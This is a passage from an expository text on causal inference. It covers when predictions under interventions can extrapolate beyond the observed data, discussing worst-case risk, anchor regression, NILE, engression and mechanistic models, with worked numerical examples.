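Suppose a trial assigns doses at random between 0 and 10. Randomisation removes confounding, so the average outcome at each dose in that range estimates f. The results might follow the line f(x) = x. But another causal function could equal x up to 10 and 20 − x above 10, where the drug becomes toxic. Both functions are continuous and fit the trial equally well at any sample size, but at dose 20 the first gives 20 and the second gives 0.

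Instrumental-variable methods have the same limitation. Jakobsen notes that they recover f only on the support of X unless the analyst adds an assumption about how f continues outside it. Christiansen and colleagues therefore use one assumption to identify f on the support and another to extend it. Their estimator, NILE, combines an instrument with linear extrapolation.

Full support does not remove confounding. In model A, X can take any value at every value of H, so positivity holds even for the hidden cause. The forecast is still wrong because nobody recorded H. *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes overlap as "entirely separate" from the absence of confounding.

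Wang and Blei proposed reconstructing hidden causes from many recorded inputs by finding a variable that makes the inputs independent of one another, and then adjusting for that variable. Ogburn and colleagues show by counterexample that this adjustment need not remove the confounding. Stronger assumptions can guarantee that the reconstruction recovers the true hidden cause, but if the inputs determine that cause exactly, positivity fails. The adjustment formula then requires average outcomes for combinations that cannot occur. For example, if the hidden cause equals the square of an input, the formula requires the average outcome when the input is 1 and the hidden cause is 10.

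## When robust prediction under hard interventions is possible

An analyst may have to choose one prediction rule before knowing which intervention will follow. The rule should never do much worse than necessary, but it need not be the best one for each intervention. Christiansen and colleagues worked out when observational data are enough to find such a rule.

### Worst-case risk and distribution generalization

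The worst-case risk of a rule g is its largest expected squared error over a stated set of interventions:

worst-case risk of g = supᵢ Eᵢ[(Y − g(X))²]

where Eᵢ is the average under intervention i. A minimax predictor makes this quantity as small as possible.

The minimax predictor can depend on facts that can't be determined from the data. Models A and B from the discussion of hidden causes have the same observational distribution, but their causal functions are x and 2x. If the only intervention is do(X = 3), the best prediction is 3 in model A and 6 in model B. Predicting 4.5 gives an error 1.5² = 2.25 above the lowest achievable in both models, and any other prediction does worse in one of them.

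Christiansen and colleagues define distribution generalization to exclude such cases. It holds if, for every tolerance above zero, a single rule comes within that tolerance of the lowest achievable worst-case risk in every observationally equivalent model the assumptions allow. With models A and B, no single rule meets a tolerance below 2.25. If the assumptions also allow every other causal slope, no single rule meets any tolerance, however large.

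The definition compares a rule with the best possible rule, so a rule can meet it without predicting accurately. Under do(X = 3) in model A, the outcome has a variance of 5 that no rule can remove. Nor does f need to be identified, as long as some rule works in all the models.

### Splitting the error under an intervention

Let Y = f(X) + N, where N is everything else that affects Y, including the hidden cause, and averages zero. An intervention on X changes neither f nor the distribution of N. Substituting for Y gives

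Eᵢ[(Y − g(X))²] = Eᵢ[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[N²] + 2Eᵢ[N(f(X) − g(X))]

The first term is the disagreement between g and f. The second is the same for every rule and every intervention. The third, the cross term, is negative when g departs from f in a way that helps predict N. A rule can have a lower error than f only if its cross term is negative.

In model A, N = 2H + e₂ has variance 5. For the regression line 2x, f(X) − g(X) = −X, so its error on observational data is 2 + 5 − 4 = 3. The −4 is the reduction in error from using X as information about the hidden cause H. Under do(X = 3), the error is 9 + 5 + 0 = 14. The last term is 0 because a constant X gives no information about H.

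In general, under do(X = x) the difference f(x) − g(x) is a constant, so the cross term is 2(f(x) − g(x)) · E[N] = 0. The error of g is then E[N²] plus the squared gap between f and g at x, so f has the lowest possible error. The cross term is also zero when a lottery sets X, because X is then random but independent of N. Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes X independent of the hidden cause.

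Their Proposition 3.1 shows that f is a minimax predictor if the set contains at least one confounding-removing intervention, whatever else it contains. Since Y − f(X) = N, the risk of f is E[N²] under every intervention in the set. Every other rule has a risk of at least E[N²] under the confounding-removing intervention, so no rule has a lower worst-case risk than f.

Rules other than f may also be minimax. Suppose that in model A, X is either left alone or fixed at 0. The error of f is 5 in both cases, while the error of 2x is 3 without the intervention and 5 with it. Both rules have a worst-case risk of 5, and 2x is the better choice, although its slope is twice the true effect of X. A good worst-case risk is therefore not evidence that a rule describes the effect of X. The tie disappears if the set of interventions includes do(X = x) for every x, because any difference between another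 rule g and f then adds to the error of g under some intervention.

### What the positive results assume

Knowing that f is minimax is useful only if the data determine f at the values where interventions may put X. Proposition 4.3 covers interventions that keep X within its support, and assumes that all observationally equivalent models share the same f at every point there. If the set of interventions contains a confounding-removing intervention, distribution generalization follows, because each equivalent model's causal function is minimax in that model. These functions agree wherever the interventions can put X, so any one of them is minimax in all the models.

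In the earlier trial that assigned doses at random between 0 and 10, the proposition covers do(X = 4) if the analyst knows that f is continuous. The trial and the continuity assumption together identify f(4), so models consistent with both agree on its value, even though no density ratio exists for this intervention.

For interventions that take X outside its support, Proposition 4.4 adds the assumption that any two functions allowed for f that agree on the support also agree everywhere else. Straight lines satisfy this, and so do the linearly extrapolating functions that NILE uses. Under this assumption, the intervened distribution can be as far from the observational one as we like, by any reasonable measure of distance.

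Both propositions also cover sets in which no intervention removes confounding, provided that all of them are confounding-preserving, meaning that the hidden cause influences X only through the same term as before. An example is a programme that adds an hour to everyone's training. Here f is usually not minimax, but knowing f lets the analyst reconstruct the intervened distribution. Suppose an instrument has shown that f(x) = x in model A. A person with X = 2 and Y = 5 then has N = 3, and would have X = 3 and Y = 6 after a shift of 1. Repeating this calculation for everyone shows that the best rule after the shift is 2x − 1, with an error of 3, compared with 4 for 2x and 5 for f.

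Some interventions are neither confounding-removing nor confounding-preserving. An example would be a policy that sets each person's training hours equal to their motivation, X := H. The scale of H can't be determined from the records, since a model in which motivation varies twice as much but has half the effect per unit fits them equally well. But in that model, the policy would make training hours vary twice as much. Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalization can fail for interventions of this kind even when f is identified. In their example, f is not minimax, and every other linear rule can be arbitrarily bad.

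### Why continuity is not enough outside the support

Proposition 4.7 shows that generalization is impossible if f may be any continuous function and the interventions reach a region with non-empty interior outside the support. For a single input, having a non-empty interior means that the region contains an interval.

In the same trial, suppose f(x) = x and a policy may fix the dose at any value up to 20. The analyst chooses a continuous rule g, using any method and any amount of data. We can then construct a rival causal function f̃ in response:

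- At doses up to 10, f̃ equals f.
- At dose 15, f̃ equals g(15) + K, for any number K we like.
- Between and beyond these doses, f̃ follows any continuous path.

Nobody in the trial received more than 10, so replacing f with f̃ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Under do(X = 15) in the rival model, the error of g is K² + E[N²]. The rival model's causal function, f̃, has an error of E[N²] under every intervention. The worst-case risk of g is therefore at least K² (10,000 if K = 100) above the lowest achievable value. Choosing a different g doesn't help, because we can build another f̃ for it.

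Continuity ruled out the spike at dose 0.4, but the closest records to dose 15 are 5 units away, so a continuous curve can still rise to any height there and come back down. The argument also works for policies that only sometimes put X in the unobserved region. If the chance is small, we need a larger K.

The proposition assumes that the analyst knows only that f is continuous. It may be true that no real drug has a response curve with a bump 100 units high at dose 15, but that knowledge does not come from the trial. Even a limit on the slope of f would restore an approximate guarantee close to the support.

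### Fixing a variable that acts through the input

A policy may fix something that influences X instead of fixing X itself. An agency can set the value of a training voucher, for example, and let people choose their own hours. Let A be the voucher value, equally likely to be −1 or 1 in the records, and let

X := A + H + e₁,  Y := X + 2H + e₂

where H, e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal variables, as before. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use this model as an example. The causal function is f(x) = x. The voucher is a valid instrument, so an analyst who knows that f is linear can identify it everywhere.

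Suppose the agency now gives everyone a voucher worth 3. This is a hard intervention on A, but motivated people still train more than others, so it doesn't remove the confounding. Let k be the average of X when A = 3. The records show how people respond to vouchers worth −1 and 1, but not to one worth 3, so k could be any number. The error of a rule bx is

(k² + 2)(b − 1)² − 4(b − 1) + 5

The table compares f with the least-squares line, which has slope 5/3, for three possible values of k.

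| Average hours k with a voucher of 3 | Error of f | Error of the least-squares line | Best slope b | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.67 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.22 | 1.18 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 5 | 47.67 | 1.02 | 4.96 |

No slope is close to the best in every row. The causal slope's error is 1.33 above the lowest error when k = 1, and the error of any other slope grows without limit as k grows. So generalization fails even though the analyst knows f exactly.

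Proposition 4.9 is the general version of this result and covers all hard interventions that set A to values in a bounded range, some of which lie outside the support of A. If f is linear, hidden confounding exists, and the response of X to A may be any continuous function, then every linear rule other than f can be arbitrarily bad, and f itself is not minimax. The bump argument here applies to the response of X to A instead of to f.

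This difficulty does not arise for voucher values that the agency has already used, because the records include people's responses to them. Peters gives a positive result for interventions on A that assign probability zero to every event with probability zero in the records. That condition rules out setting a continuous A to an exact new value, and Peters cites Proposition 4.9 to show that the condition can't simply be dropped when A acts nonlinearly.

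### When a non-causal rule does better

If the analyst also knows that X responds linearly to A, then k = 3 for a voucher worth 3, and 1.18 is the best slope in the table. Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, finds such compromises between least squares and the causal slope. It splits the residual Y − bX into the part that a linear regression on A can predict and the remainder, and then chooses b to minimise

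E[(remainder)²] + γ · E[(part predicted by A)²]

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the method puts more weight on making the residual unrelated to A. In the voucher example, b then approaches the instrumental-variable estimate, which is the causal slope.

In the example, the part of the residual that A predicts is (1 − b)A, whose mean square is (b − 1)². The mean square of the remainder is 2(b − 1)² − 4(b − 1) + 5. The quantity to minimise is therefore

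(γ + 2)(b − 1)² − 4(b − 1) + 5

This is exactly the error of bx when the agency fixes the voucher at √γ. Vouchers closer to zero give smaller errors, so the method minimises the worst-case risk over all voucher values between −√γ and √γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the same equality for linear models in general. It covers interventions that shift the system in the directions in which A moves it, up to a size set by γ.

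With γ = 5, the slope is 9/7, or about 1.29. The table gives the errors of three rules when the agency fixes the voucher at various values and when the government fixes X itself at 3.

| Rule | Slope | Voucher at 1 | Voucher at 1.8 | Voucher at 5 | X fixed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 14.33 | 9.00 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 6.06 | 5.73 |
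| Causal function | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal function f has a lower error than anchor regression only for vouchers larger than about 3.46. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that the causal function is often too conservative, because real disturbances are rarely arbitrarily large. But their argument applies only to interventions that leave the confounding in place. If somebody fixes X itself, no rule has a lower error than f, however small the chosen value.

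Anchor regression can work even when A is not a valid instrument. If A affects Y or the hidden cause directly, the data may not identify f, but the guarantee still holds for shifts like those caused by A. Peters gives a similar result for an instrument that cannot separate the effects of two inputs. In the earlier example with one voucher and two inputs, the coefficient pairs (3, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3) all make the residual unrelated to the voucher, so each pair's error does not change with the voucher's value. Among all such pairs, the one with the lowest error on observational data is minimax over every possible voucher value. It could still give a wrong forecast if somebody fixed just one of the inputs.

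Jakobsen noticed that anchor regression has the same form as K-class estimators, a family that economists had used for decades and that includes ordinary and two-stage least squares. Jakobsen also proved that K-class estimators have similar robustness properties.

The causal function f can predict worse than the regression line when the hidden cause itself changes. If a campaign raised everyone's motivation by t in model A, the error of f would be 5 + 4t² and the error of the regression line, 2x, would be 3 + t². The line does better at every t because higher motivation also raises X, and the line uses X as a proxy for motivation. Rothenhäusler and colleagues find the same pattern in a simulated example.

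### Misjudging the interventions

To use a non-causal minimax rule, the analyst has to specify the set of possible interventions, and may get it wrong. By Proposition 3.4, the rule's worst-case risk is no higher than that of f if all the interventions that actually occur belong to the specified set, but it can exceed that of f if some lie outside the set, even when every function is linear.

The anchor regression rule with γ = 5 is designed for vouchers up to √5, or about 2.24. If the agency offers a voucher worth 10, the rule's error is 12.18. The analyst could also be wrong about the kind of intervention. If the government fixes X at 10, the rule's error is 13.16. The error of f is 5 in both cases. The accuracy lost by choosing f is also easier to see in advance, because an analyst who has identified f can compare its error on the records, 5, with the 3.67 of least squares.

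Worst-case risk ignores how likely each intervention is, so minimizing it is not always the right goal. Suppose that in model A the intervention do(X = 3) occurs with probability p, and otherwise there is no intervention. The expected error is 3 + 11p for the regression line and 5 for f, so f is better only if p is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent. An analyst who knows p can minimize expected error instead of worst-case risk.

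A single rule may also be unnecessary. A government that assigns training hours knows whose hours it assigned, so it can use f for those people and the regression line for people who chose their own hours. A single robust rule is most useful when its user can't tell whether an intervention has happened, or when other people choose their interventions after seeing the rule.

### When someone fixes only some of the inputs

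Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study people who respond to a prediction rule. An insurer might set premiums with a rule based on a car's safety features and colour, which are both correlated with claims. Customers can lower their premiums by adding safety features, which also reduces claims, or by choosing a different colour, which doesn't. Even if the insurer doesn't know what customers want or how they will respond, its error can't exceed the rule's worst-case risk over everything they are able to do. The actual error may be much lower, because customers want low premiums and don't care whether the insurer predicts badly.

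In such settings people usually control only some of the inputs, and the causal function may then not be minimax even if they fix those inputs exactly. Consider the model

X₁ := e₁,  Y := X₁ + e₂,  X₂ := Y + e₃

where the noise variables are independent with variance 1. X₁ could be a treatment, Y the severity of a disease and X₂ a later symptom score. The rule x₁ uses only the direct cause of Y and has an error of 1. The rule (x₁ + x₂)/2 also uses the symptom score, and its error is ½. Under do(X₁ = 3), both errors stay the same, because X₂ still depends on e₂ and therefore remains informative about Y.

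This doesn't contradict Proposition 3.1, which requires all the inputs together to be independent of the noise in Y. Christiansen and colleagues warn that a hard intervention on only some inputs may not satisfy their conditions. Such an intervention can also take the inputs outside their joint support.

If somebody can fix X₂ as well, the symptom score becomes dangerous to use. Under do(X₂ = 10), the error of (x₁ + x₂)/2 is 26.25, while that of x₁ is still 1. Kühne and colleagues handle this distinction with a set of inputs called the stable blanket, which consists of:

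- the direct causes of Y
- the direct effects of Y that nobody can manipulate, either directly or through another direct effect of Y
- the other direct causes of those effects.

In the example, the stable blanket is X₁ and X₂ if people can fix only X₁, and X₁ alone if they can fix both. Kühne and colleagues prove that, among rules that don't use the manipulable effects of Y or anything downstream of them, the best predictor based on the stable blanket has the lowest error under every allowed intervention. It also has the lowest worst-case error among all rules if the interventions can be strong enough to remove any extra information about Y from the variables it leaves out.

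Their example shows why this last condition matters. Y is the result of a fair coin toss, and people can manipulate one of its effects, X₂. A second effect, X₁, equals Y when X₂ = 0, but when X₂ = 1 it differs from Y with probability p, which is below ½. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor always gives a probability of ½ and has a squared error of 0.25. However X₂ is manipulated, a rule that uses both effects has a squared error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p = 0.1. Leaving X₁ out increases the error because X₁ remains informative about Y under every manipulation of X₂.

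These results concern predictors computed from the full distribution. Kühne and colleagues note that interventions can move the inputs outside the training support, and that learning such a predictor from data there requires extrapolation assumptions, which they do not address. Their theory therefore does not remove the obstacle in Proposition 4.7.

### Shifts in directions that the records do not show

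The propositions of Christiansen and colleagues mostly establish whether generalization is possible. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any rule can do when generalization is impossible. They study linear models with hidden confounding in which future shifts may move the inputs in directions that never varied between the training environments. They also assume a limit on the size of the causal coefficients, because without one the worst-case error could be infinite.

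Models A and B illustrate the idea. With no voucher in the records, suppose the analyst knows only that the causal slope is between −3 and 3, and a future policy will add t to everyone's X. If the causal slope is c, the shift adds (c − b)²t² to the error of the rule bx. The largest error over all the slopes that fit the records is

3 + 2(b − 2)² + (3 + |b|)²t²

Without a shift, the best choice is the regression slope, b = 2. For t = 1, it is b = ⅓, which guarantees an error of at most 19.67, compared with 28 for the regression slope. Once t exceeds about 1.15, the best choice is b = 0, which leaves X out of the prediction. Even then, the guarantee gets worse as t grows, because the outcome may respond to the shift in a way the analyst can't predict.

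Kostin and colleagues prove the general version. For large shifts in unseen directions, the best rule does not use the inputs in those directions, and its worst-case error grows in proportion to the square of the shift's size. Anchor regression is generally no longer optimal, because it protects only against shifts in directions seen in the training data. If all future shifts are in unseen directions, its worst-case error grows at the same rate as that of least squares.

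Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, consider an analyst who also has a few samples from the target distribution. They give conditions under which even one sample from outside the training support is enough for extrapolation. These conditions restrict how the distribution may shift, within a model where hidden variables generate the data and the causal mechanisms change as little as possible. Their result does not conflict with Proposition 4.7, which concerns an analyst who has only the observational distribution and knows only that f is continuous.

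## Assumptions that extend a function beyond the data

Analysts usually know, or are willing to assume, more about a response than that it is continuous. Extra assumptions make a forecast outside the support possible if they leave only one way to extend the function from its values on the support. They can do this by giving f a formula, restricting its shape, or describing the mechanism that produces the outcome.

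### A known formula

Suppose f is a weighted sum of known functions, such as 1, x and x², and only the weights are unknown. Christiansen and colleagues point out that the values of f on the support then determine it everywhere, provided that the only weighted sum equal to zero throughout the support is the one whose weights are all zero. Three different doses are enough to determine a quadratic, but two are not. If the records contain only doses 4 and 6, adding c(x − 4)(x − 6) to f changes nothing at either dose but adds 224c at dose 20.

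The forecast fails if the formula is wrong, and an error that is small within the range of the data can become large outside it. Suppose that f(x) = x − 0.02x² in the earlier trial, which assigned doses at random between 0 and 10, but the analyst assumes a straight line. The best-fitting line is about 0.8x + 0.33. It is typically off by 0.15 within the trial's range, but at dose 20 it predicts 16.3 when the true average is 12.

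If the noise has variance 1, a trial of 100 patients would detect the curvature only about a third of the time. A trial of 10,000 would detect it easily, but the analyst would still have to assume that the same quadratic continues up to dose 20.

### Straight lines outside the data

NILE, the method that Christiansen and colleagues propose, doesn't need a formula for the whole curve. It allows almost any smooth shape within the observed interval and assumes that f continues in a straight line on either side. If the largest observed value is b, then for x above b

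f(x) = f(b) + f′(b)(x − b)

where f′(b) is the slope at b. The curve just inside b determines both f(b) and the slope, and therefore everything beyond b. The same rule applies below the smallest observed value.

Inside the interval, NILE builds the curve from splines, which are smooth functions made of cubic pieces. A curve built from 50 splines has 50 unknown weights, and with hidden confounding the rank condition requires at least as many instruments. NILE creates them by applying 50 spline functions to a single recorded instrument A. It then chooses the weights that minimise the sum of three terms:

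(squared residuals) + λ · (squared part of the residuals that A predicts) + γ · (squared curvature)

A larger λ moves the fit from least squares towards the causal function, as in anchor regression, and a larger γ makes the curve smoother. NILE sets λ to the smallest value at which a statistical test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the residuals are unrelated to A. If the least-squares fit already passes the test, NILE leaves it almost unchanged.

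Christiansen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of NILE approaches the lowest achievable worst-case risk as the sample grows. They assume that the true f belongs to the class of functions NILE uses, that the instrument satisfies the rank condition, and that some technical conditions hold.

They also tested the method on simulated data sets of 200 records each, drawn from

X := α₁A + α₂H + α₃e₁,  Y := f(X) + 0.3H + 0.2e₂

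where A, H, e₁ and e₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Changing the three α's changed the strength of the instrument and the confounding, while the variance of X stayed at 1/3. For each setting they drew 100 random functions f and measured each method's worst error over hard interventions that fixed X at some value in [−x, x], for x up to 2. Since X could never exceed 1.73 in the records, the widest intervals always reached outside the support.

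Under strong interventions, NILE had clearly lower errors than a nonparametric instrumental-variable method, which cannot reliably extend the curve beyond the data. Inside the observed range, NILE was slightly worse. Without confounding, NILE matched an ordinary regression that also extended its curve in a straight line, and the average λ was 0.015. At two higher levels of confounding, the average λ rose to 2.4 and 5.1, and the ordinary regression became increasingly biased.

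The simulations favoured NILE because every true function was exactly straight outside the middle 90 per cent of the distribution of X. They therefore show how much the assumption helps when it is true. In a further experiment, Christiansen and colleagues gave the functions random curvature outside that range. NILE's errors under strong interventions grew with the curvature, but a straight-line continuation was still better than none.

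Those errors can be large. A function with constant curvature k departs from its tangent by kd²/2 at distance d. With k = 4, the strongest curvature in the experiment, the gap at distance 1 is 2, almost ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The slope at b is also hard to estimate because few records lie near the edge, and any error in the slope produces a prediction error that grows in proportion to the distance.

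### Noise that reaches past the last dose

Monotonicity was enough to rule out a spike at a dose inside the observed range. Outside the range it does much less, because an increasing function can rise as steeply as it likes after the last record. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, show that monotonicity becomes far more useful if the noise enters before the nonlinear function:

Y = g(X + η) instead of Y = g(X) + η

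For example, η might be the difference between the dose a patient takes and the amount the body absorbs. Some patients on the highest recorded dose then absorb more than that dose, and their outcomes contain information about g at those higher amounts.

Suppose doses are spread between 5 and 10, g(u) = u², and η is uniform between −2 and 2. The analyst knows only that g is increasing and that η is independent of the dose and has median 0. With unlimited records, the analyst can find g(12) in three steps:

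1. At every dose the median outcome belongs to a patient with η = 0, so the medians give g between 5 and 10. In particular, g(10) = 100.
2. At dose 8 the highest outcome is also 100. Since g is increasing, the patient with this outcome absorbed 10, so the largest value of η is 2.
3. At dose 10 the highest outcome is 144. That patient absorbed 12, so g(12) = 144.

Nobody took a dose of 12. The same method gives g at points in between. At dose 9, 75 per cent of outcomes lie below 100, so 75 per cent of patients have η below 1. At dose 10, the 75th percentile of outcomes is 121, so g(11) = 121.

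An ordinary regression can't use this information, because it keeps only the average outcome at each dose. Engression fits the whole distribution. A neural network takes X and a random number and returns a simulated outcome, and training minimises

E|Y − Ŷ| − ½E|Ŷ − Ŷ′|

where Ŷ and Ŷ′ are two independent simulated outcomes for the same X. The first term rewards simulated outcomes that lie close to real ones, and the second rewards variety among them. The sum is smallest when the simulated distribution matches the true one.

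Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, engression recovers g up to the largest observed X plus the largest value of η. Noisier data therefore allow g to be extrapolated further. In the example this limit is 12, which determines the median outcome under do(X = 12) but not the average, because half the patients given that dose would absorb more than 12, where g is still unknown.

The method assumes that the noise enters where the model puts it. In the example, outcomes span 64 units at dose 8 and 80 units at dose 10, which rules out noise that is added after g and has the same distribution at every dose. But noise added after g could spread out as the dose rises, and a model with such noise fits equally well and implies nothing about g(12). The method also fails if a hidden common cause makes η depend on the dose.

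Engression can still give a definite answer when the noise is added after the function is applied. Shen and Meinshausen study a quadratic response observed at only two values of X. The fit approaches the straight line through the two points. This line is wrong unless the true function is linear, but it is less erratic than an unconstrained fit.

They also compared methods on real data from fields such as climate science and public health. In each of 590 tests, they trained the methods on the lower or upper part of a predictor's range and measured squared error on the rest. The table shows how often each method did much worse than the best method in the same test, with the neural networks' settings chosen by cross-validation.

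| Method | Error over 10% above the best | Error over twice the best |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 3% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 11% |
| Neural network, least squares | 56% | 25% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 28% |

These results are encouraging for prediction outside the training range, but they are weaker evidence about interventions because nobody set the predictors. Shen and Meinshausen also tested almost every pair of variables in both directions, so many of the tests can't have predicted an effect from its cause.

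### Extrapolating through an intermediate variable

When the agency offered a training voucher larger than any it had tried, the forecast failed even though f was linear, because hours of training could respond in any way. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, make the opposite assumption. The voucher has a linear effect on hours, while hours may have a nonlinear effect on earnings:

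X := mA + V,  Y := f(X) + N

Here A is the value of the voucher, V is everything else that affects hours, and N is everything else that affects earnings. A hidden cause such as motivation may link V and N, but A is independent of both. The average outcome under do(A = a) is then E[f(ma + V)], and the analyst can find it as follows:

1. Regress hours on voucher value to find m.
2. Calculate V = X − mA for each person.
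3. Compare people with the same V. Their hours differ only because of their vouchers, so E[Y | X, V] = f(X) + λ(V), where λ(V) is the average of N at that V. If A and V vary together widely enough, this equation determines f at all the hours that occur in the records.
4. Average f(ma + V) over everyone's V, using the new voucher value for a.

If m = 1, f(x) = x² and V has mean 0 and variance 2, the average outcome for a voucher worth 3 is 3² + 2 = 11, even if no earlier voucher was worth more than 1. The method works because V varies enough that some people with small vouchers already trained for as many hours as people with the new voucher would. To ensure this for every voucher value, Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that V can take any value. They also prove that a regression of earnings on voucher value alone would not be enough.

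The forecast would be wrong if the effect on hours tapered off as vouchers got larger, and records of small vouchers might not show this. It would also be wrong if a voucher added more hours for some people than for others, because the model shifts everyone's hours by the same amount.

Saengkyongam and colleagues extend the method to hidden intermediate variables, where the analyst observes only features that are a nonlinear transformation of them. Recovering the hidden variables up to a linear transformation and a shift is enough, because a linear effect of A remains linear after such a change. They study interventions on A because they regard a hard intervention on the hidden variables as ill-defined. Their experiments use simulated data.

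### New combinations of familiar inputs

When every input value occurs in the records but some combinations do not, an assumption about how the inputs combine can supply the function's values for the missing combinations. For example, a trial might measure average symptom scores for two drugs but give no patient both.

| | Without drug B | With drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Without drug A | 100 | 70 |
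| With drug A | 80 | Unknown |

If the drugs' effects add up, f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) for some functions u and v, where a and b equal 1 for patients who take the drug and 0 otherwise. Then

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 80 + 70 − 100 = 50

But perhaps each drug removes a fixed share of the symptoms. Drug A leaves 80 per cent and drug B leaves 70 per cent, so the two together would leave 100 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 56. Both rules could be described as "no interaction", and both fit the three known cells exactly. If the drugs interfere with each other, the score could be some other number.

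With ten yes-or-no inputs, an additive model can predict the average outcome for all 1,024 combinations from as few as 11 of those averages. The other 1,013 predictions depend on the assumption that the inputs' effects add. The observed combinations must also make it possible to tell those effects apart, which the records of the two joined light switches did not.

Dong and Ma studied additive functions in 2023. According to Shen and Meinshausen, they evaluated a model's average performance on a new distribution in which each input's own distribution has not shifted much. They did not consider the error at a particular new point, which a hard intervention on all the inputs requires.

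Factor models apply a similar idea to whole distributions. They write a joint distribution as a product of factors, each involving only some of the variables and interventions. In the simplest case, with two interventions a and b, the probability of outcome y is proportional to φ₁(y, a) · φ₂(y, b). Dividing out the factors gives

p(y | 1, 1) ∝ p(y | 1, 0) · p(y | 0, 1) / p(y | 0, 0)

For a yes-or-no outcome, this means the odds multiply. If the odds of recovery are 1 with neither treatment, 3 with the first alone and 2 with the second alone, they are 6 with both, which is a recovery rate of 86 per cent.

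In *Intervention Generalization*, Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023) use such models to predict the results of new experiments from past ones. The analyst states how the distribution of the manipulated system factorises and does not have to model hidden confounding or feedback explicitly. They warn that a proposed factorisation may not always be informative, but it leads to claims that researchers can test directly against data. They applied their algorithms to semi-synthetic experiments. As with additivity, a forecast for a new combination of interventions would fail if the interventions interacted in a way that the factors leave out.

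### A mechanism where the data run out

Scientific knowledge of how a system works can also connect observed cases to unobserved ones. In October 2026, Cao proposed using a mechanistic model for this purpose only where the data lack overlap. The example is again a policy under which everyone stops a weight-loss drug after six months. Some types of patient sometimes stop at that point, and other types never do. The average outcome under the policy is

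(share who sometimes stop) · (their average) + (share who never stop) · (their average)

For the first group, the correction based on the probability of stopping makes the choice of model nearly irrelevant. For the second group, the forecast relies on an energy-balance model in which the drug reduces food intake, while weight loss raises appetite and lowers the energy the body uses.

Patients who never stop taking the drug still provide information about its effect during treatment. Their weight before treatment and the records of similar patients who did stop provide information about their appetite without the drug. The model's equations combine this information to forecast what would happen if these patients stopped, which nobody has observed.

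The forecast fails if the equations leave out something important. The equations alone imply that a patient who stops treatment will eventually regain all the lost weight. In Cao's simulated patients, habits learned during treatment also keep daily intake lower by 40 kilocalories for each kilogram lost. Changes in appetite and energy use oppose the weight loss by roughly 120 kilocalories a day per kilogram, so these patients permanently keep off about a third of the weight they lost.

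To allow for such omissions, Cao adds a correction term to the equations and limits its size to a chosen number ε. The method then gives the range of forecasts from all versions of the model that fit the data with a correction no larger than ε. When ε = 0, the range is a single number if the data determine the model's parameters and don't contradict the equations. If the correction can take enough different forms, increasing ε widens the range towards the one the data allow when no mechanism is assumed.

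Cao tested the method on 200 simulated data sets of 2,000 patients each, about 10.6 per cent of whom belonged to types that never stopped at six months. Their true average weight loss under the policy was 5.67 per cent. The exact equations were rejected in every data set, as were corrections limited to a quarter of the true size. When the limit was at least half the true size, the range contained the true average in at least 99.5 per cent of data sets.

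The ranges were 2.2 to 3.0 percentage points wide when Cao did not restrict which patient characteristics could affect which parts of the mechanism. Because the group is small, this width adds only about 0.3 points of uncertainty to the average for all patients. A linear extrapolation without the mechanism had an average error of 0.49 points, less than the width of those ranges, but it gave a single number with no sign that it was wrong.

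The simulation was favourable in one respect, because the correction term could represent the omitted effect exactly. Cao has not yet applied the method to clinical data.

### Testing an assumption about unobserved values

Observational records cannot test these assumptions outside the support, because functions that agree on the support fit those records equally well. But an assumption often has consequences inside the support too, and the records can contradict those.

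For example, suppose the trial of two drugs used three doses of each and lacked only the combination of the two highest doses. An additive model has five free parameters, and the trial gives eight averages, so the averages must satisfy three equations if the model is right. A clear violation would refute additivity. Even if the equations hold, the drugs might interact only at the missing combination. Cao rejected the exact energy-balance equations with the same kind of test, using the weights of patients whom the data covered.

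Another check is to hide the edge of the data and try to predict it, as Shen and Meinshausen did in their 590 tests. This shows whether a method would have worked at an earlier edge, but not whether something changes beyond the current one. In the earlier example of a drug that becomes toxic above dose 10, a straight line fitted to doses below 7 would predict the average outcomes between 7 and 10 perfectly, but it would also predict 20 at dose 20, where the true average is 0.

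Evidence for a mechanism can also come from outside the records. Laboratory studies and trials in other patients may show how appetite responds to weight loss, even if they never test the policy itself. This is an advantage over assuming, for example, that the function continues in a straight line, which may have no justification beyond convenience. The analyst still has to assume that the mechanism works the same way in the patients concerned.

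Later records sometimes supply part of the missing data. After a drug shortage or a change in insurance, some patients may stop treatment who would never have stopped before. Cao suggests using their outcomes to calculate how large a correction term the older data would have needed to predict those outcomes. If patients respond to treatment the same way in both periods, the true correction must be at least that large. In the simulation, this check added no information because the omitted effect also acted on patients who had stopped in the earlier period, and the older records had already ruled out the same small corrections.

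The check gives only a lower limit on the correction. An analyst who uses that limit for patients who still never stop must assume that predictions of their outcomes need no larger a correction than predictions for the newly observed patients did. Cao acknowledges that this assumption cannot be checked.

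## Bounds, abstention and gentler interventions

An analyst who does not trust any formula or mechanism enough to extend f beyond the data can still use a limit on how fast f can change to calculate a range for the outcome. If that range is too wide to be useful, the analyst can leave the uncertain inputs out of the prediction or study a policy closer to what people already do.

### A limit on the slope

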